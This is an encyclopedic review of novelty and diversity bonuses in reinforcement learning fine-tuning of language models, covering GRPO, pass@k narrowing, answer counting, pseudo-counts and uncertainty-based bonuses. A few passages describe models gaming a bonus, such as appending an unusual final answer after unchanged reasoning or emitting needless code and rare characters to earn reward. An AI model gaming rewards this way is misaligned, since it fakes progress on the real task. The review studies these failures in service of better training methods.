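# Novelty and diversity bonuses in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

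## How reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers, and what a bonus adds

Novelty and diversity bonuses are rewards added to the reinforcement learning of language models for answers that are rare, unfamiliar, uncertain or different from one another. They supplement the reward for doing the task. Interest in them has grown since 2024 because reinforcement learning makes models more accurate but often more repetitive. When sampled a hundred times on one question, a model tends to give fewer distinct answers than it did before training.

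### How the training works

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses, called a policy in reinforcement learning. Models first learn by imitating existing text. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own complete responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

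The scores originally came from human preferences. In the usual procedure, described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), annotators see two responses and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, called the reward model, on many such choices until it gives preferred responses higher scores. OpenAI used one at scale for InstructGPT in 2022. A reward model can score anything, including a poem, but its score is only an estimate of what people like. In mathematics and programming, a short program can instead check whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether the code passes its tests, and return 1 or 0. These scores are called verifiable rewards, and most of the evidence on narrowing comes from training that uses them.

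Training then has to turn scores into changes in the model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model writes a group of K responses, which receive rewards r₁ to r_K. Response i then gets an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

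Suppose a group has four responses, two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. This calculation uses only the rewards, not the text. The two correct responses therefore each get +1 whether they match word for word or one uses algebra and the other a geometric argument that the model has hardly ever produced.

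With this formula, hard problems can also contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. When all four responses fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

### Why the range of answers shrinks

Indifference to variety can do harm because training adds more probability to correct answers that were already likely than to rare ones. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* for an idealized setting where training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). In that setting, the optimal policy multiplies the base probability of every rewarded response by the same factor. If one correct solution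 starts at 20% and another at 2%, a factor of 2 raises them to 40% and 4%, so the first gains 20 points and the second only 2.

That is lopsided, but the ratio between the two solutions has not changed. Sampling changes it, because training can only reward responses the model produces. In eight attempts, the 20% solution has an 83% chance of appearing at least once, and the 2% solution has a 15% chance. When the rarer solution doesn't appear, it gets no reward and becomes less likely relative to the one that did. Over many steps, the common solution can crowd out the rare one, which researchers call diversity collapse.

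The standard way to look for it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Evaluators estimate pass@k by drawing n responses, counting the c correct ones, and computing the share of k-sized subsets that contain at least one correct response, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. At large k, this measures breadth more than reliability. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@256 of about 92%. If that rate falls to once in ten thousand, pass@256 drops to 2.5%, although pass@1 falls by less than one percentage point.

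### What the pass@k curves show

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem (k = 1). As k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. In one training run tracked step by step, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

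A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach correct answers just by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly.

Other studies report similar results. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote among sampled answers but not pass@k. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems. Supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions) reduced the diversity of answers somewhat, and further reinforcement learning left it much lower. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems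 that a model got wrong before training but solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 samples for each.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a policy as a mixture of solution strategies that many problems share. For example, suppose 90% of the problems can be solved only with strategy A and the other 10% only with strategy B. A base model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training shifts the mixture to 90% A and 10% B, pass@1 rises to 82%, but success on B's problems falls from 50% to 10% per attempt. By pass@4, the base model is slightly ahead, 93.8% to 93.4%.

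Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that solves some problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. Under this assumption, a diversity bonus can improve both pass@1 and pass@k only if ordinary training gave up more breadth than its accuracy gain required. The result depends heavily on the assumption, because if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can concentrate on it and lose nothing.

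The evidence for the crossover is also weaker than the 2025 plots suggest. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-tested nine public models under a stricter standard, which required the trained model to be reliably ahead at some k and reliably behind at a larger one. At the usual limits on response length, only one of the nine passed, narrowly, and it failed after correction for multiple tests. The length limits distort the comparison because unfinished responses count as wrong. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, one base model left 30.6% of its responses unfinished, compared with 12.2% for a trained version.

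Yang then raised the cap to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems, screened for overlap with one model's training set. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall below their base at values of k between about 10 and 60. The results did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. Yang also used GRPO to train four versions of one small base model. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096.

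In that work, training improved results on hard problems on average. The deficit came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, where the trained model had settled on one repeated wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. The narrowing therefore looks real but uneven across problems, and an average can hide it.

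### When training widens what a model solves

Reinforcement learning sometimes enables a model to solve problems it rarely solved before. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, taught the model Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then gave it problems too long to finish that way within the token budget. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved these problems even with 1,024 attempts. After training with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every success used at least one valid shortcut that merged several steps, and the earlier training had never demonstrated the shortcuts that the team analyzed.

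Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found a smaller effect in a model with a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts, and the base model solved 77. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, both models solved 84. The four-question gap is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the circuit result, since both tasks require chaining steps together.

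Cai and colleagues report a much larger gain. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the method also trains on solutions that a teacher supplies for problems near the edge of the model's ability, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. There also seem to be limits to what reinforcement learning can teach. In the coding experiments of *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a trained model solved variants of its training tasks that it had rarely solved before, but it still solved almost none of the tasks that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

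In these results, plain training on mathematics often narrows a model's answers, but not always. The models tested were open and fairly small, mostly between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

### What a bonus adds

A bonus changes the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In its general form, response i receives

$$R_i = r_i + \lambda\, b_i$$

where r is the task reward, b the bonus and λ its weight. Zhai and colleagues trained one variant of their search model this way, with λ = 0.1 and a bonus of 1 whenever a response retrieved a set of documents not yet seen in the current training batch.

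In the earlier group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, giving the second correct response a bonus of 1 at that weight changes the rewards to 1, 1.1, 0, 0 and the advantages to about +0.90, +1.09, −1.00, −1.00. Training now favors the unusual correct answer a little over the familiar one. When every response in a group fails, a bonus breaks the tie by giving an unusual wrong answer a positive advantage. Much of the dispute is about whether this encourages useful exploration or nonsense.

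Bonuses differ mainly in what they compare a response with. Historical novelty bonuses reward answers that have seldom come up so far in training. Other bonuses use the model's own predictions, rewarding a response when the model assigns it low probability or when its predictions are uncertain. Group diversity bonuses compare a response with the others sampled for the same prompt, so the same text can receive the bonus in one group but not in another.

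The first two ideas are older than language models. In classical reinforcement learning, agents in mazes and video games earned extra reward for reaching states they had rarely visited, or states where a predictor made large errors about what would come next.

A bonus of this sort is different from a token-entropy term, which many training recipes also include. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token:

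$$H = -\sum_t \pi(t)\log \pi(t)$$

A term that raises H makes the choice of each next word more random, but it doesn't necessarily make whole answers more varied. A model that keeps switching between "so" and "thus" can have high entropy and still write the same proof each time. Another model might choose between algebra and geometry with its first word, at even odds, and write fixed text from there. Its average entropy per word would be close to zero, even though it produces two quite different solutions. Yue and colleagues saw a practical sign of this gap between entropy and variety when they made a trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still trailed the base model on pass@k.

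Papers do not use these terms consistently. Gai and colleagues' "entropy bonus" rewards a whole response for being improbable under the base model, so it is a bonus in the sense used above. It helped on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, but did worse than plain GRPO on MATH500, a set of competition-style math problems. They attribute the difference to the number of correct solutions per problem, because variety is worth some lost accuracy when there are many.

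Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, note that entropy terms and count-based bonuses both need careful tuning against the task reward. They prefer to train directly on pass@k. Among researchers who use bonuses, some reward rarely tried answers, some reward what is unfamiliar or uncertain to the model, and some reward differences within the group. Others work on tasks where only a reward model can judge quality, and others want the bonus to guide exploration without being part of the final model's reward. They disagree about what models do to earn the bonus when any response is eligible, whether limiting it to correct responses prevents abuse, and whether GRPO, whose group averages introduce their own bias, produces the diversity the bonus is meant to encourage.

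## The case for rewarding rarely tried answers

The most direct way to encourage variety is to count how often a model has given each answer to a question and give extra reward for the rare ones. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) make the fullest argument for this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They began by checking how well a model explores its training questions during ordinary training.

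### What ordinary training leaves untried

In each pass through the training data, the model generates a group of responses to every question. After ten passes with 16 responses each, it has made 160 attempts per question. Song and colleagues compared the attempts made during training with the same number from the base model, which is not updated between attempts. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on an easy set of 7,500 mathematics questions and a harder set of 3,840.

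Training solved new questions faster than plain sampling from the base model at first, but its progress on unsolved questions tailed off sooner, and with enough samples it had solved fewer questions in total. This comparison counts every training question solved at any point during training, whereas the pass@k crossovers described earlier measure only the finished model.

The number of distinct answers also fell, even on questions the model had never solved. A group of answers that are all wrong contributes nothing to GRPO's reward-driven update, so if questions did not affect one another, the model would keep answering the unsolved ones as the base model does. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing learned on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones, where variety is most needed. They call this the transfer of diversity degradation. However, training and plain sampling leave somewhat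 different questions unsolved, which could explain part of the gap. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* hints at a similar effect, warning that mixing easy problems into a training set can be detrimental.

### Turning counts into a bonus

Counting final answers is much more practical than counting whole responses, since a model almost never writes the same long solution twice. Even with many samples, the base models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. A short table per question can therefore store the counts.

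The bonus comes from a standard method called the upper confidence bound (UCB). If someone estimates an option's value by averaging N noisy rewards, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. UCB adds an amount of that size to the option's estimated value, which gives little-tried options the benefit of the doubt. For answer a to question x, the bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

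where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer during training. It pays 1 when N = 1, 0.5 when N = 4 and 0.25 when N = 16. Song and colleagues multiply it by a weight λ of 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, then add it to the advantage, after GRPO has standardized the task rewards.

This plain version helped the models solve more training questions, but it did not reliably help on tests. At the best checkpoint of each run, its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, though by less than a point each time. The likely reason is that UCB was designed for noisy rewards, where trying an answer again gives more information. A mathematics checker always returns the same verdict, so one failed attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong, yet the bonus is still 0.5 when N = 4. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers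 hurts generalization.

Their remedy is to subtract a baseline, so that the bonus can also be negative. One variant subtracts the average bonus of the other responses in the group, but this can still reward a common answer. Suppose the model has given an answer 100 times, for a bonus of 0.1, and the rest of the group repeats an answer given 400 times, for a bonus of 0.05. The first answer still gets a net bonus of 0.05. The other variant subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, the net bonus is positive if N is below 4 and negative if it is above 4.

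Suppose three responses to an unsolved question give the answer 12 and a fourth gives 7, with counts of 25 for 12 and 1 for 7. The bonuses are 0.2 for 12 and 1 for 7. After subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by 0.2, each response with the answer 12 gets −0.06 and the one with 7 gets +0.10. Plain GRPO would give all four zero.

The bonus matters much less when a group contains both right and wrong responses. In such a group of eight, every advantage has a magnitude of at least about 0.38, and the bonus can shift it by at most 0.1. The bonus therefore can't make the advantage positive for a rare wrong answer or negative for a familiar correct one.

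Song and colleagues set the bonus to zero in groups where every response is correct, for both baseline variants. The ordinary advantages in these groups are all zero, so the bonus alone would decide the update. By the time every response is correct, the correct answer usually has a high count. At N = 100 its bonus after subtraction is −0.4, so training would push the model away from the correct answer. Other bonuses have the same problem.

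They also exclude the final answer from the update, because otherwise the model could earn the bonus by reasoning exactly as before and writing an unusual number at the end. With the answer masked, training changes the probability of the reasoning that led to it, but not the probability of the answer given that reasoning. They do not report how often a model would exploit this loophole without the mask.

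### Penalizing repeats within a group

A historical count does not by itself make a model's answers differ from one another at any one time. A model could earn the largest bonus by giving the same little-tried answer eight times in a row, then moving to another answer on the next pass. It would explore widely over training and still show no variety when a user samples it. Song and colleagues therefore tested a group diversity bonus, which they call Batch:

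$$b_i = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

Here the sum counts the other responses in the group that give the same answer. If five of eight responses agree, each of the five gets −4/8, or −0.5, and a response with a unique answer gets 0. The bonus doesn't depend on answers from earlier passes, so it has the opposite weakness. A model could repeat the same eight distinct wrong answers on every pass and never be penalized.

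The measurements largely match this reasoning. In groups of eight responses to unsolved questions, GRPO produced 4.81 distinct answers on average, the constant-baseline variant 4.86 and Batch 5.39. The difference between GRPO and the constant-baseline variant is within the variation between runs. On solved questions, all three methods produced about 2.3 distinct answers. During training, though, Batch solved fewer questions and found fewer new answers than the constant-baseline variant.

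Song and colleagues tested the models on four sets of competition-style problems. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in percent, at the end of training.

| Method | Llama, easy set | Llama, harder set | Qwen, easy set | Qwen, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Plain count | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
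| Mean baseline | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| Constant baseline | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The constant baseline has the highest pass@1 in three columns, and Batch has the highest pass@32 in three. These two methods and the mean baseline all beat GRPO on pass@1 in every column, although one lead is only a tenth of a point. Each figure averages three runs, and for Llama the standard deviation of pass@32 reaches 3.4 points, so the consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than any single gap.

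The bonuses also slowed the loss of breadth but did not stop it. For Llama on the harder set, pass@32 fell from 47.4 at its best checkpoint to 36.2 at the end with GRPO, and from 46.9 to 41.0 with Batch.

The reason subtracting a constant works is less clear. As Song and colleagues note, it leaves the expected update unchanged, because shifting every response's advantage by the same amount has no effect on average. The improvement could come from how updates behave with only eight samples, or from the zero bonus in all-correct groups, which the plain variant lacks. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

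Song and colleagues' results support discouraging repetition more than rewarding rarity. On the easy set they chose a constant of 1, so a new answer gets a bonus of 0 and every repeated answer gets a penalty. Batch also uses only penalties, and a version that instead added 1 for each unique answer brought no meaningful improvement.

Counting helped most on difficult training questions. In one experiment, Song and colleagues trained on only 996 questions, all of which the Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. Both the constant baseline and Batch solved more of them during training than GRPO did. However, training on these questions did not meaningfully improve results on the test problems with any method.

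### What the theory assumes

Song and colleagues also analyze counting as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees a reward. Each option stands for one complete reasoning text. The L texts lead to only m final answers, with m much smaller than L, and the expected reward depends only on the answer. They measure regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best answer.

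Their first theorem shows that every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least of the order of min(T, L), however few answers there are. If only one text leads to the best answer, and the learner can't tell which texts share an answer, the learner may have to search through a large part of the L texts. The detailed version of the theorem replaces L with L/s, where s is the number of texts that lead to the best answer. If 1,000 of a million texts lead to it, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 attempts.

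The second theorem gives a UCB method that counts answers, with expected regret of at most the order of

$$\sqrt{mT\log T}$$

This is the usual bound for a problem with only m options, so it no longer depends on the number of texts. But the theorem assumes that once the learner has seen one text lead to an answer, it can identify every other text that leads there. For example, after one failed attempt ending in 42, a model would have to recognize and avoid every line of reasoning that ends in 42.

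No language model can do that, and Song and colleagues call the assumption idealized. They therefore prove a version in which the learner can rule out only some of those texts. The bound then gains an extra term of (1 − ρ)/p, where p is the share of texts that lead to the best answer and ρ is the share of all texts that the learner can rule out after seeing the wrong answers. If p is 0.001, that term is 1,000 when the learner can rule out nothing and 100 when it can rule out 90%. The case for counting answers therefore depends on how much learning from one solution carries over to others with the same answer, which the experiments do not measure directly.

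### Counting reasoning that never repeats

A tally of final answers doesn't distinguish between different methods that reach the same answer. An algebraic and a geometric solution that both end in 42 add to the same count, even if the model has hardly ever used the geometric one. Since a mathematics question usually has one correct answer, any extra variety in the tally comes from wrong answers.

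A method that rewards unusual reasoning has to count how often the model has reasoned that way before, but exact repeats almost never occur. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the model has written something similar. Its method, MERCI, gets these estimates from a network trained to predict coin flips, a technique from earlier reinforcement learning research.

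Each time the model reaches a point in a text, the method draws 20 random values of +1 or −1 and trains the network to predict them from an internal representation of the text so far. Nothing can predict a fair coin, so the network's best guess for a text it has met N times is the average of the N draws. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits, the average is +1, 0, 0 or −1 with equal chance, so the expected square is 1/2. In general it is 1/N:

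$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert f(s)\rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{N(s)}$$

where f(s) is the network's output for text s and d is the number of coins. The network stores no table of past texts. Because it works from representations, passages with similar representations also tend to get similar counts.

The counter is a separate copy of the language model with a small prediction network attached. Before reinforcement learning starts, Zhang and colleagues train that network on responses from the original model, so that common phrases do not look new.

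MERCI then adds the 1/N estimates across a response and takes the square root of the sum, because it treats each estimate as the variance of an uncertain reward. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, this gives 10. Adding the square roots instead would give 100, which would make long responses look far too promising. The final formula also divides the sum by the response's length.

On mathematics problems, MERCI counts only the 30% of tokens with the largest estimates in each response toward the bonus, then drops any that stand alone. It also excludes material unrelated to the solution, such as needless code, meaningless repetition and rare characters that the model produces only because they earn the bonus.

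The method compares the remaining bonus with those of the other responses in the group, sets below-average bonuses to zero and adds the rest to the advantage. A cap limits the added bonus to half the magnitude of the response's ordinary advantage, so a wrong response with an advantage of −1 can rise to −0.5 at most. When all responses to a question fail, their ordinary advantages are zero, so the cap removes the bonus entirely. Song and colleagues' bonus has the most influence in those groups, so the two methods encourage exploration on different questions.

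Zhang and colleagues tested MERCI on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, with GRPO and its later variant DAPO. Across six benchmarks, MERCI raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO. Average pass@k, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the benchmark, rose from 65.8% to 67.4% with GRPO and from 66.9% to 69.0% with DAPO. The largest gain with GRPO was on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where pass@256 rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of three problems. The results do not include variation between repeated runs.

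The GRPO versions were compared after 120 training steps. When plain GRPO training continued to step 260, average accuracy rose slightly to 41.0%, but pass@k fell to 61.6%. The paper gives no corresponding result for MERCI, so we don't know whether the bonus would have prevented that decline.

Most of the narrowing remained on Spider, a benchmark for writing database queries that was outside the training data. The original Llama model had a pass@16 of 94.6%, compared with 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% with MERCI. The bonus recovered less than a quarter of the loss, although it also raised accuracy on a single attempt from 74.7% to 78.0%.

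Without the filter that removes irrelevant material, average accuracy fell to 38.9%, below plain GRPO. A pseudo-count can apparently reward novelty unrelated to solving the problem, so someone has to decide in advance what to exclude.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, retrained two models that could use tools and tested them on five mathematics competitions. Counting helped again, with MERCI raising average accuracy over DAPO from 21.6% to 23.5% for one model and from 52.0% to 53.8% for the other. But on these tests it had no clear advantage over a method based on token entropy, a simpler signal that involves no history, which reached 23.9% and 53.4%.

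The same study examined whether pseudo-counts group similar reasoning together. Without such grouping, a learner counts each rewording of a poor strategy separately and tests that strategy again and again. In a bandit version of the problem, the study proves that if every poor strategy has m wordings, separate counts eventually multiply regret by m. In model outputs, 16 updates on one line of reasoning raised the pseudo-counts of alternatives that used the same approach by 5.5% and lowered those of different approaches by 3.2%. The counter seems to distinguish strategies from wordings, though the effect is small.

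### Which tasks allow counting

A bonus for rare final answers requires a way to tell whether two answers match, but not which answer is right. Some researchers therefore use these bonuses in training without an answer key, where the main reward is for agreeing with the majority of the model's own samples. That reward tends to push the model toward whichever answer was already most common, even if that answer is wrong.

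One such method, from *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives an answer a bonus of (1 − n/K)(1 − u), where n is the number of responses, out of K, that give the answer and u measures uncertainty. An answer that appears in 2 of 16 responses gets 0.875 before the uncertainty discount. The discount is meant to avoid promoting rare answers that are just noise.

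*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) examines how large such a bonus must be. In a simplified model with one leading answer and equally likely alternatives, a rare-answer bonus added before GRPO standardizes the rewards prevents collapse only if its weight exceeds 1/log(K − 1) for K samples, or about 0.37 for 16 samples. In an experiment on MATH-500, a bonus kept more correct answers among the samples and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1. Without an answer key, the bonus can keep a correct minority answer available but doesn't indicate that the answer is correct.

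Longer outputs are harder to count. An exact count gives no guidance for essays or poems, because the model almost never writes the same one twice, so every response has a count of 1 and earns the same bonus. Song and colleagues limit their method to tasks with checkable answers and a manageable number of possible outcomes, and they tested it only on problems that take a single exchange. Pseudo-counts apply to more tasks, and researchers have also used them in training on human preferences, but they depend on which texts the counter treats as similar.

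## The case for rewarding what is unfamiliar or uncertain to the model

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count lines of reasoning by grouping similar responses. They summarized each response as a vector, multiplied it by a random matrix and kept only the signs of the result, which sorts similar vectors into the same cell. Responses in rarely visited cells would earn a bonus. But most responses landed in the same cell or neighboring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

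Dai and colleagues, like several other groups, use signals that training already produces. A language model assigns low probability to reasoning unlike the text it has learned from, and its internal vectors differ between texts with different content. If these signals track what the model has yet to learn, they can guide exploration without a separate count of what the model has already tried.

### Prediction error as a measure of familiarity

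Random network distillation, a method from 2018, starts with two small neural networks that have the same design but different random weights. One of them, the target, never changes. Training adjusts the other, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output on every text that comes up. Since the target's outputs are arbitrary, the predictor can match them only on texts similar to those it has already trained on, and a large error marks unfamiliar text:

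$$e(q,o) = \lVert f_P(q,o) - f_T(q,o)\rVert^2$$

Here q is the question, o the response, f_P the predictor and f_T the target.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapted this to language models in a method called IMAGINE. It scores only complete responses, because they found that scoring every partial response as the model writes it badly hurt performance. Five responses of between 253 and 701 tokens, for example, contain 2,434 partial responses, and most of these are short, because all five responses pass 100 tokens but few reach 700. Scoring them all trains the predictor mostly on short texts, so texts start to score as novel just because they are long.

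The method rescales the errors to run from 0 to 1 within each batch, multiplies them by 0.5 and shrinks them as training goes on. It adds this bonus only to the advantages of wrong responses, after GRPO has standardized the task rewards. In a group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the advantage of the most unfamiliar wrong response can rise from −1 to at most −0.5. Adding the bonus before standardization could turn a small bonus into a penalty, because GRPO subtracts the group average.

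Gao and colleagues tested IMAGINE mainly on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Countdown-4, where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, average accuracy over five runs rose from 38.7% with GRPO to 47.4% with IMAGINE. Results varied by about five points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The gains were smaller on easier tasks. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 71.3% when some puzzles had only three numbers, and from 80.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K. The reported 22% improvement on AIME 2024 amounts to solving 11 of the 30 problems instead of 9.

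IMAGINE's networks are also probably too small to tell whether two arguments differ mathematically, so it is unclear what they recognize. They turn text into vectors of 16 numbers and pass these through layers of 16, 8 and 1 neurons. Gao and colleagues show that the predictor's error fell more slowly with IMAGINE than with GRPO, and they take this as evidence of wider exploration. The evidence is weak because the bonus directly rewards responses with a large error.

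### The model's uncertainty about its own answers

Dai and colleagues' method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), needs no extra network for its simpler version. It uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it. The bonus is the logarithm of perplexity, or the average surprise per token:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where T is the number of tokens in the response. If every token had a probability of 0.9 when the model chose it, B is 0.11. If every token had a probability of 0.75, B is 0.29.

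The bonus enters the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. With a task reward r of 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, the total is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega\min\left(\frac{|r|}{3},\, B\right)$$

where ω is a weight that falls during training. The cap of one third prevents the bonus from making a wrong response look better than a correct one. It also means that the bonus stops distinguishing between responses once the typical token probability drops below about 0.72.

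Suppose a group has two correct responses with B values of 0.1 and 0.3, and two wrong responses with the same values. If ω is 1, the rewards are 1.1, 1.3, −0.9 and −0.7, and the advantages are about +0.90, +1.09, −1.09 and −0.90. Training favors the correct answer that the model was less sure of, and it penalizes the confident mistake more than the less confident one. Dai and colleagues prove that both effects hold in general for an idealized update, up to the cap. An entropy term can't produce these effects, because the entropy at a given step is the same whichever token the model chooses.

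Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and tested it on four benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 48.2% with GRPO to 50.6% with the bonus, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The gain in average accuracy depended on how the bonus's weight changed during training. A constant weight left the average at 48.2%, and a linear decline raised it to only 48.7%. The best schedule kept the weight high early and then cut it abruptly. Since they compared the schedules on the same four benchmarks, some of the 2.4-point gain may come from picking the best of several runs.

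The more unusual finding is calibration collapse. Early in plain GRPO training, correct responses had lower perplexity than wrong ones, so the model's confidence carried some information about whether it was right. This gap shrank and eventually disappeared, but with the bonus it lasted throughout training. Some methods rely on such a gap because they sample many answers and keep the one in which the model is most confident.

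The theorem doesn't fully explain why the perplexity gap between wrong and correct answers persists. Penalizing confident mistakes widens the gap by raising the average perplexity of wrong answers, but favoring unfamiliar correct answers narrows it by raising the perplexity of correct ones. The first effect seems to have been larger in this experiment, though the evidence comes from one small model.

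CDE's second signal needs a critic, a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. GRPO has no critic, but the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains one alongside the policy. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, each making its own prediction, and used the standard deviation of the predictions as the bonus. If four heads predict 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.21 before scaling, and if all four predict 0.5, it is zero. They capped the bonus at a third of the magnitude of each token's advantage and added it to that advantage.

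PPO alone averaged 46.5% on the same benchmarks. Using two heads gave 46.6%, while 4, 8 and 16 heads gave 48.5%, 48.1% and 48.6%. Disagreement among the heads also behaved roughly as a measure of unfamiliarity should. It fell during training and was lower on training questions than on questions from two other datasets.

### Novelty in the model's internal vectors

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, look for novelty in the vectors that a model computes as it processes text. They average the last-layer vectors over the tokens of each response to get one vector h per response. Dai and colleagues had found such summaries too crude for counting by cells, but a bonus can instead use the distances and directions between vectors.

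The formula comes from linear regression. Suppose a weighted sum of the entries of h, written θ·h, predicts the reward, apart from random noise with a variance of 1. The weights θ are unknown. Before any data, assume that each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/λ, independently of the others. The precision of this estimate, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix, starts at λI, where I is the identity matrix. Each scored response then adds information about the weights in the direction of its own vector, which raises the precision by hⱼhⱼᵀ. After n responses the precision is

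$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j h_j^\top$$

and the covariance of the weights is Σ⁻¹. The variance of the predicted reward for a new response is therefore

$$b(h) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$$

The elliptical bonus is large when past responses are little help in predicting a new response's score. Computing it requires only the vectors that represent the responses, not the past rewards.

For example, in two dimensions with λ = 1 and three past responses that all have the vector (1, 0), Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another response at (1, 0) earns a bonus of 1/4, one at (0, 1) earns 1, and one at (0.6, 0.8) earns 0.36/4 + 0.64 = 0.73. Vectors with the same bonus form an ellipse, stretched along the direction that the earlier responses cover.

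This bonus generalizes the count bonus. If each kind of response had its own axis, a kind seen N times would receive 1/(λ + N), whose square root is close to the count bonus of 1/√N. The advantage of vectors is that a response between two familiar ones also counts as partly familiar.

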